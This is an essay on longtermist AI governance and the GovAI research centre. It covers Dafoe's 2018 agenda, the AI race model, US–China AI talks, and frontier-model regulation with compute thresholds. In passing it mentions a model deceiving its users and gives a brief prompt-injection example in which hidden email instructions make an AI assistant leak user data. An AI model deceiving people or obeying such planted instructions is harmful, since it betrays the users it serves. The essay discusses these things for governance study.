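# Longtermist AI governance and the GovAI research tradition

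## What longtermist AI governance is and how GovAI began

Longtermist AI governance is a small field of research and policy work on how to manage the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Its members worry most about outcomes that could last for generations, such as human extinction or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one of the oldest groups in the field. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it at Yale University in 2016, and it now has offices in London and Washington, DC.

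### Governance, safety and ethics

Governance is broader than government. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) described it as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms and institutions as well as laws. In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) used "AI governance" in two senses. Descriptively, it means the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Normatively, it means the aspiration that these arrangements lead to good decisions, where "good" includes effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive.

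On this account, AI governance includes statutes on AI, company rules about who may approve the release of a model, and unwritten habits among researchers of keeping dangerous results to themselves. The two senses also explain how one person can complain that the world has no AI governance while another points to hundreds of pages of it. People use the same phrase for the study of these rules and norms, and for the field that studies them.

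AI safety is technical work on building AI systems that behave as intended. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field, distinguished this work from AI governance. Governance researchers study whether the people who build and use advanced AI have the incentives, time, training and resources to do so for the benefit of humanity. For example, devising a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users is safety work, while getting a company to run the test when a rival is about to launch is governance work.

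AI safety and AI governance overlap more than the example suggests. In his handbook chapter, Dafoe compares the problem of controlling an AI system with the older problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties, which societies have only partly solved. He expects the two problems to become entangled as AI gives some of these organizations more power. Even if safety research succeeded in producing a perfectly obedient system, putting it under the control of an unaccountable general would be a disaster for governance.

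AI ethics is another neighbouring field, and much of it focuses on harms AI can already cause, such as hiring software that marks down women or a face-recognition error that sends police to the wrong address. Some scholars describe this work as a rival to research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Dafoe thinks this dispute is often misplaced. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also help with later, extreme ones, and he wants the field to welcome people with different motives. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone also discuss this supposed tension in a paper that GovAI (2020) lists among its publications.

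Dafoe is right that some work serves both sides. An auditor with enough access to check a model for racial bias already has some of what is needed to check it for dangerous skills. But the two sides still disagree about priorities, because researchers' time and funders' money are limited, and a group worried about extinction will choose different problems than one worried about hiring software.

### Longtermism as a motive

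Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument starts from the claim that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Some events could cut that future short or make it permanently worse, so even slightly reducing the chance of such an event could do enormous good. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation.

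The arithmetic is useful only to someone who can tell which actions lower the risk, and people in the field admit they have had trouble with this. In the early 2020s, its most experienced people disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and there were few policy goals that most of them were confident would do more good than harm.

Longtermist AI governance, a term that seems to come from Dafoe, is AI governance work done for longtermist reasons. It includes research, policy practice, advocacy and training new people. Some researchers do abstract work, trying to establish what to aim for, for example by estimating when transformative AI (AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power) will arrive. Others design plans to reach a given aim. People doing more practical work turn the plans into specific requests to a ministry or company, argue for them, and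 put them into effect. By a rough count in 2022, only about sixty people worked in AI governance for longtermist reasons.

The definition depends on motive, which makes it hard to apply. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within twenty years has strong reason to work on preventing it, even if they hold no view about distant generations. GovAI is a good test of the definition because it began among longtermists and has since changed both its institutional home and its audience.

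### From Yale to Oxford and out again

The ideas came first from Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study humanity's largest risks and prospects. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly outperform human minds and how hard they would be to control. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, Dafoe described his own centre as part of this line of thought.

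Dafoe's academic subject was war. GovAI's list of papers for 2020 includes work he co-wrote on how one state's attempt to coerce another can provoke it, what makes a coercing state's assurances believable, and whether votes for women help to explain the peace among democracies. Such work leads naturally to the question of what rival states will do with a powerful new technology. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from the same year, is instead about how to build machines that can cooperate and help people to cooperate. Six of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

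In 2016 Dafoe started the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale. GovAI (2026) describes the best AI systems of the time as "more or less toys", good at Go and Atari games. In 2017 Dafoe, by then also a research associate at FHI, told an EA conference in Boston that superhuman AI in strategically relevant domains was likely within several decades, and he called for research on "AI grand strategy". The Governance of AI Program opened at Oxford that year and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, inside FHI, in 2018. Sources therefore give two founding dates, 2016 for the Yale group and 2018 for the centre under its present name. The first annual report, GovAI (2018), describes the field as still in its infancy.

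In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, which led GovAI to leave the University of Oxford. The university would not allow him a dual appointment, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his having one, so the group decided to become a nonprofit. It had considered a similar move before, partly to escape university administration and partly because most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. For a time it stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI.

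Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group with a doctorate in international relations, took over as director. He likes to test arguments that his colleagues find attractive. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which GovAI lists among its 2020 pieces, he examined the claim that the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from the Neolithic to the twentieth century, a pattern that would suggest much faster growth to come. In another piece from that list, he defended some optimism about privacy, arguing that people have gained privacy from relatives and neighbours even while institutions have learned more about them. He has also questioned the classic arguments for AI catastrophe, though he does not conclude that work on AI risk is a waste of time.

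FHI stayed within the University of Oxford, which closed it on 16 April 2024 after what FHI described as growing administrative headwinds in the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI had already left the university. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, where it expected a larger pool of recruits and easier access to policymakers (GovAI 2025).

### What "independent" meant

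GovAI dates its independence from 2021, when it separated from Oxford. It became its own legal entity in 2024, and so calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

In between it had a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project without a charity of its own. The sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism at the relaunch and later Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. According to a conflict-of-interest policy from those years, Garfinkel had the final say within the group, but the Effective Ventures trustees had authority over GovAI as a whole. GovAI's advisory board could only make recommendations, although GovAI undertook to follow them. It also described itself as operating autonomously from the sponsor's other projects.

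GovAI finished separating from Effective Ventures in 2024, while Effective Ventures was turning all its projects into separate organisations. According to GovAI, its parent body is now a US 501(c)(3) charity that wholly controls a British nonprofit company. The advisory board became a board of directors with real authority. On its current website, GovAI writes that it left the university in 2021 "in order to become" an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which is accurate but makes it easy to miss the three years it spent under an EA charity.

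Critics in the EA community objected to Dafoe's dual role as soon as GovAI announced its plans in 2021. He led long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind while chairing the advisory board of GovAI, which studies how states might regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI's policy asked anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision concerned, and anyone with a strong one to offer no opinion on it either. This rule is sensible for decisions about a particular paper or candidate, but it does less about the choice of research topics, because a researcher may avoid a subject without anyone making a decision. Dafoe's conflict ended when he left in 2024, as the formal board took over.

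### Is GovAI still longtermist?

Dafoe explains that the 2018 agenda concentrates on extreme risks because it addresses scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". GovAI's report on 2025 is written for different readers. It describes GovAI's mission as helping decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, and GovAI's director asks how they can get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, as well as how they can protect the public. One of the year's studies estimates that American companies have on average 17% of their workforce's tasks directly exposed to language models, and 47% once companies partly build the models into other software. Another finds that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would have a similar total cost in the United States and the United Arab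 Emirates.

If motive defines longtermist AI governance, readers cannot tell from the data-centre study whether it belongs. A longtermist might write it because the location of computing power affects which states control the most powerful models, but an economist who cared only about American industry could have written the same pages. Funding does not reveal a researcher's motive either. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported AI governance for longtermist reasons, but as of 2021 most of that money had gone to people who, so far as it knew, were not longtermists.

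Defining the field by subject avoids guessing at anyone's beliefs. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, describes a community that studies the problems of increasingly capable AI and the options for governing it. This definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out the original group's distinctive reason for caring about some of these problems far more than others. A report's subject is also weak evidence of a longtermist motive. In a GovAI report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti measures the danger of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker in expected deaths per year and in dollars. A reader with no interest in the far future can accept every step of the argument, even though Open Philanthropy has also funded work on preventing pandemics for longtermist reasons.

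The connections between people have changed least. Helen Toner, who sits on GovAI's board, is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, a larger policy research group where few of the staff have longtermist motives. Toby Ord, also on the board, was a researcher at FHI and is now at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so the university that GovAI left has a governance group again. GovAI reports that the Institute for Law and AI, which approaches the same problems through legal research, has taken on former GovAI fellows. These organizations share people and problems but not a single set of beliefs, so if the network defines the field, the field includes many people who would not call themselves longtermists.

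On this evidence, GovAI is longtermist in its origins and many of its connections, but no longer in its stated purpose. It now calls itself a think tank, says that most of its work concerns security and the economy, and mentions neither longtermism nor effective altruism when it describes itself. The 2018 agenda already had a section on inequality and job displacement, so GovAI's research on jobs doesn't prove that it has turned away from longtermism. Dafoe also warned in the agenda's preface that a focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean that those were the most important ones. GovAI's audience has changed more clearly, from people who already gave priority to extreme stakes in 2018 to officials and companies who may never have considered whether to do so.

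## The argument of Dafoe's 2018 research agenda

Dafoe opens his agenda with a scenario in which a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will arrive first, how hard it will be to build the systems safely, or what rules should apply to their use. Dafoe wants researchers to prepare for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

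Dafoe's case for working on AI governance has five premises. AI may transform the world within decades. The worst harms would fall largely on people who did not cause them, including foreigners and later generations. Competition makes developers less cautious. Good institutions could greatly reduce the danger. Hardly anyone is working on those institutions.

### Three clusters and four catastrophes

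Dafoe sorts the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI could do, when, and how much safety would be given up. One of its questions is whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, since any inspection agreement would depend on that. AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city. Dafoe asks, for example, how much it matters whether the leader in an AI race is far ahead. Ideal governance corresponds to the city's laws, infrastructure and master plan. One of its questions is who should be entitled to make which decisions, and by what voting rules. Dafoe admits that this cluster is the least developed.

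Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe, including robust totalitarianism and war between great powers, possibly nuclear. In robust totalitarianism, lie detection, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons make a tyranny very hard to remove. Dictators have usually needed officers willing to carry out repression, and machines would remove that need. War might start because a state expects a rival's AI to bring a decisive advantage and attacks early, or because a crisis escalates faster than people can manage.

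The agenda also covers the danger that drew many longtermists to the subject, which is that broadly superhuman AI whose aims do not fully match human values could cause extinction or another permanent loss. Dafoe cites a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly, though most also thought a good outcome very likely. Finally, humanity might avoid these dangers and still lose what it cares about through competition. If every company and state must repeatedly choose between its values and its competitive position, those that keep their values may gradually lose power.

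Only misalignment requires a machine to escape human control. The other three catastrophes could happen even with perfectly obedient systems.

### Will AI transform the world soon?

In 2018 Dafoe reported that AI experts saw about a 10% chance within ten years, and about 25% within twenty, of AI that could change welfare, wealth or power as much as the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution. A footnote cites a survey he had co-written, where the probabilities are for AI that is better than all humans at all tasks, a more demanding threshold. He cautioned that the respondents had no known skill at forecasting.

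The ten years, counted from publication, end in August 2028. No AI system in late 2026 is better than people at everything, so the event in the survey has not happened. But AI now matches or beats experts at a growing range of research and programming work. Dafoe's looser wording requires only capabilities that *could* bring radical change, and there is a good case that such capabilities have arrived. Some of his examples of AI's limits are also out of date. He wrote that AI could not yet solve Winograd schemas, simple puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but language models have long since learned to do so. One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10%, but the experts of the time now look too cautious.

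In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to an EA conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI would matter enormously but questioned what follows from that. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the industrial revolution go well for people today, and the answer is probably not much. A longtermist needs leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and will then stay good or bad for a very long time, and a technology can be important without offering any.

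An audience member objected to Garfinkel that AI, as a problem-solving machine, seems different in kind from the steam engine. Garfinkel answered that the strongest reason to think so is that people may hand more and more control to machines and be unable to take it back. He found this plausible over a long enough period but did not expect a point of no return soon. If the handover takes a thousand years, researchers today can do little about it. The disagreement is thus largely about speed, and AI progress since 2018 has strengthened the case against his view.

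Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, raise a more hostile objection in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that believers in them have driven the effort to build general-purpose AI, using promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse. They see that effort as a choice, and a bad one, because engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything. They prefer narrow systems with defined purposes.

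Some of the people Gebru and Torres have in mind helped with the agenda. Dafoe thanks Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early writer on AI catastrophe) and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). But an idea can be true whatever its origins, and a general or a finance minister can want powerful AI without being influenced by Extropianism. The point about choice is harder to answer, because Dafoe expects transformative AI this century "absent an interruption in development" but has no section on whether anyone should interrupt it.

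### Harm to other people

Dafoe treats all four risks as negative externalities, the economist's term for harm to someone other than the person who causes it. The usual example is a factory that poisons a river. People downstream can at least sue the factory, but nobody represents everyone an AI catastrophe would harm, many of whom may not have been born yet.

A company has some reason to be careful not to destroy humanity, because its own shareholders would die too, but only in proportion to its own share of the loss. Dafoe points to Enron's false accounts, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In each case, the pursuit of profit produced a scandal even though the company had many sensible employees and outside regulators.

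### A model of the race

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition with large gains from being ahead of others. He cites *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), whose model shows how such a race could lead careful people to take terrible risks.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

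Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the ceiling *µ* is low, teams differ little in skill, so skimping on safety gains a lot of ground. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

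If two teams with *µ* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. It also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. At *e* = 1 each extra win is worth *s*, so a team gains by cutting safety until *s* falls to one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At *e* = 0.5 each extra win is worth half as much, so cutting safety never helps and both teams choose complete safety. In general, when teams have no information about capability, safety is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

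Now suppose both teams know their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader will be only as careful as it can be without tempting the other team to overtake. At *e* = 1, its safety equals the gap between them, 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At *e* = 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6. The weaker team would have to drop its safety below 0.3 to overtake, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the weaker team stays behind. A narrower lead would make the leader less safe in both cases.

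Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually increases the danger. A third team raises the 50% in the table to 67%. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. The report recommends building trust between rivals and merging their projects.

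The model assumes that skimping on safety always helps a team to win and that the winner takes a single gamble with no second chance, both of which a sceptic would dispute. Dafoe himself lists more hopeful possibilities. Companies may not want to build unsafe AI, just as they do not want to build bridges that fall down. Early accidents may also bring lawsuits and regulation that force companies to be careful, though he adds that this works only if recoverable accidents come first. The danger also depends on how much safety costs. If it adds 1–10% to the cost of a system, racing may do little harm, but if it costs more than the system itself, almost any competition is dangerous. Dafoe also lists "we don't know" as a possibility.

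Dafoe is also unsure whether a narrow lead is always worse, and cites an economic model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work he also cites, warned that talk of an AI race can itself do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* explains how racing could undermine good intentions, but its percentages describe hypothetical teams and do not estimate real-world risk.

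### When would rivals cooperate?

If racing is the problem, states need a way out of it. Dafoe conjectures that they are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI when:

1. both sides see a strong interest in an agreement and expect little from acting alone;
2. they otherwise trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the deal is simple and stable;
4. anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
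5. a side that keeps its word loses little if the other cheats, for example because cheating would take a long time to pay off;
6. neither side has much other reason to cheat.

In 2018 Dafoe thought AI did poorly on the last four. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if both sides came to see the danger, and about trust, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

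Dafoe also describes four kinds of international agency. The mildest would set safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The next, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization, would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violations. A third, stronger agency could enforce the rules itself. The last would follow the Atomic Development Authority, a 1940s plan for an international body to control dangerous nuclear materials. Its AI equivalent would have a monopoly on developing the technology and would be outside the control of the great powers. Dafoe notes that the nuclear plan failed and asks what would persuade great powers to give up so much this time.

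The talks between the United States and China in late 2026 tested Dafoe's conditions. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI".

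Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

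Both governments evidently see some shared danger. But Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the US government still expects to achieve much by acting alone. The two governments also have little trust in each other. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

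The military rule is simple, which helps, but "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a list in ten seconds. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the rule will work. An outside inspector would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had made a decision. A state could also secretly remove the person with a software update, and would be tempted to if faster decisions won battles.

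This outcome fits Dafoe's conjectures. With most of his conditions weak, the two governments agreed only to talks and a norm, the least formal of the arrangements he describes, and the eight points in Xinhua's list don't include an agency. This is weak confirmation, because anyone sceptical of diplomacy would have predicted the same.

In the race model, teams become less careful when they learn about each other's capabilities, but an agreement requires each side to know what the other is doing. A good inspection would therefore have to reveal a rival's precautions without revealing its capabilities. Dafoe asks whether inspectors could examine a machine's objectives separately from its capabilities, which would expose fewer technical secrets.

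### Control, surveillance and capture

Dafoe writes that preventing new extreme risks may require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with a ready ability to shut them down. Several cooperating powers might be able to do this, or it might require a concentration of authority. He also mentions the properties one would want in a "candidate world hegemon". This is alarming from someone who puts robust totalitarianism first in his list of catastrophes.

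Dafoe asks for the arrangement that would infringe least on people's freedom, and he wants institutions that can resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of a majority. He lists the safeguards of constitutional government, such as fair elections, independent courts, protected rights and the division of power. He also hopes that cryptography will let inspectors search data for signs of wrongdoing without reading everything else. But elections and courts work inside states, and he doesn't explain who could overrule a global authority with a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology.

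Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and the view that a better world is one with more total wellbeing. People who judge every danger by its effect on a vast future may accept drastic measures to protect that future, including mass surveillance. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is worth having, and the public to have a say in which risks to take.

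Dafoe can reply that he asks what publics, cultural groups and governments want from AI, and calls for scholars of religion, ethics and public opinion to help find out. This answers only part of the criticism, because researchers can study and accurately report what people want without giving those people any power over the decision.

### Neglect, and reasons that change

The last premise was the easiest to defend in 2018. Garfinkel estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. Dafoe thought the work was neglected partly because its benefits would be spread across the world and future generations, so no company or state would gain enough to pay for it. Presidents now discuss AI at summits, and the subject as a whole is no longer neglected. But his explanation still applies to work that brings no one profit or power,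 such as designing an inspection scheme that both the United States and China could accept.

A subject may also attract few people because the case for it is weak, and Garfinkel found gaps in each version he examined. AI might make great powers more likely to fight, but hardly anyone had studied how much more likely, and a mid-sized war might have no effect on the far future. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but outside the major religions he could think of few human choices that had lasted for many centuries, and fewer whose effects anyone could have predicted. The published arguments about catastrophic accidents relied on one system suddenly leaping ahead of all others and then receiving a simple goal, but machine-learning researchers tend to give a system feedback on its behaviour while its abilities grow.

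He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. This may mean that the community settled on the conclusion first. He saw the same drift in himself, as he had gone from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying more about instability. Outsiders were unlikely to correct the error, since sceptical AI researchers seldom took the time to answer the arguments in detail. A sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, put the lack of good critics first among the talk's lessons.

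Garfinkel still favoured the work, reasoning that no other cause had a decisive argument behind it either, and that AI had plausible routes to lasting influence that very few people were exploring. He kept this view in a July 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he supported the continued growth of AI safety as a field.

Dafoe's view later broadened. In a 2020 essay on the opportunities in AI governance, he described three perspectives on advanced AI. The superintelligence perspective, familiar from Bostrom's book, focuses on one or a few systems far more capable than people, and on who or what controls them. The ecology perspective considers many kinds of AI system, some like agents and others like tools, and the danger that can come from how they compete and interact. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes economies, armies and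 governments as people find uses for it. This perspective also appears in his 2022 handbook chapter. A researcher who takes it may study jobs, inequality or nuclear stability and still be working on extreme risks, because such changes can make war or tyranny more likely.

The 2018 agenda already put war and totalitarianism beside misalignment, and distinguished accidents in a single AI system from "systemic" risks that arise among many competing actors. One example it gives is a nuclear war that starts without any accident or misuse, because AI has changed the military balance faster than governments could adapt. This gives Dafoe a good defence against the objection that the broader picture could look like the drift Garfinkel warned about, since it gives people a reason to keep working on AI even if they stop believing in superintelligence.

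## Policy ideas for the most capable AI models

Dafoe's 2018 agenda consists mostly of questions, whereas *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes rules that a legislature could adapt. Its 24 authors included researchers from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not imply agreement with the whole paper.

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues used the term only for those that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Some of the group would have dropped this condition, because a regulator would have to judge a model's dangers before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

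### Three problems and some remedies

Developers don't fully know what their models can do. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly with more data and computing power, but a particular skill, such as answering questions in Farsi, can improve abruptly, though researchers dispute how abrupt these jumps are. Users also find new skills after release. For example, telling some models to reason step by step made them much better at hard problems. The paper calls this the unexpected capabilities problem, and it means a model can pass its safety tests and later turn out to be dangerous.

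The deployment safety problem is that nobody can reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it leaks the user's data. Filters can't always recognise misuse, because the same paragraph may be used as advertising or propaganda.

Proliferation makes both of these problems worse. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy was far cheaper. In February that year, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on public websites.

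For these reasons the paper proposes that regulation begin while a company is still building a model. Developers, academics and consumer representatives would work out safety standards, which governments could later make binding. Disclosures, audits and protection for whistleblowers would help regulators learn what companies were doing. Governments could enforce the standards with anything from voluntary certification to fines and licences. A company might need a licence to release a model, as a drug maker needs approval to sell a drug, and perhaps another to train one. The paper reserves licences for the riskiest work and warns that they could be excessive for the models of 2023.

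Under the proposed standards, a company would check a new model for dangerous skills, test how well people can control it, and let outside experts do the same. The results would determine whether and how the company releases the model. After release, the company would keep reassessing it, for example with a light check every three months.

### What became law

Much of this is now law in the European Union, and parts of it are law in California and New York. All three apply their strictest rules to a small group of models or developers. The EU and California identify that group partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

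The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These requirements are close to the 2023 paper's list.

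California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Those companies must publish a safety framework that states which risks from their models they will not accept and how they will avoid them. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires the largest developers to write safety plans and report incidents.

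None of the three laws requires a licence to train or release a model. Legislators were more willing to adopt the proposals for giving regulators information than the proposal for a government veto. Even so, the United States lost its federal reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order in January 2025.

### How to count a model's compute

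A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

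This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training the model would therefore take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

A company can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, and the cloud provider that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler concluded that compute was the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

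A fixed line catches more models each year as chips improve and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from GovAI, estimated how many:

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | about 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Fewer models will be subject to legal requirements, since the EU's rules, for example, apply only once a company puts a model on the EU market. Even so, a rule written for a handful of models may soon cover dozens. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

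### Does compute track danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, became a leading critic of the thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that compute is an increasingly poor guide to ability. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores by small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data and access to tools can make a model more capable while adding little to its FLOP count. Governments also never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker doubts that anyone could, because researchers are bad at predicting which skills appear at which scale.

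Developers can also evade a loosely defined measure. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such sequences below half of the training data. Hooker would prefer a threshold adjusted each year based on the models released, and a risk index that combines several measures.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker mistakes the purpose of compute thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and would use it only as a first filter, then test the model to decide which safeguards it needs. Capability tests measure danger better, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. Hooker's moving threshold has a similar problem if it depends on a whole year's releases, because a company could not know in advance whether its model would exceed it.

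The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose only some time and money to extra checks, but less well for dangerous models below it, which get no closer look. The EU partly addresses this by letting its AI Office also designate models for scrutiny based on their capabilities.

One part of the defence is now out of date. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. A year later, xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half the total.

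GovAI published *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) by Toby Ord, who sits on its board. Ord is worried about inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses to answer a request. Companies have learned to improve answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

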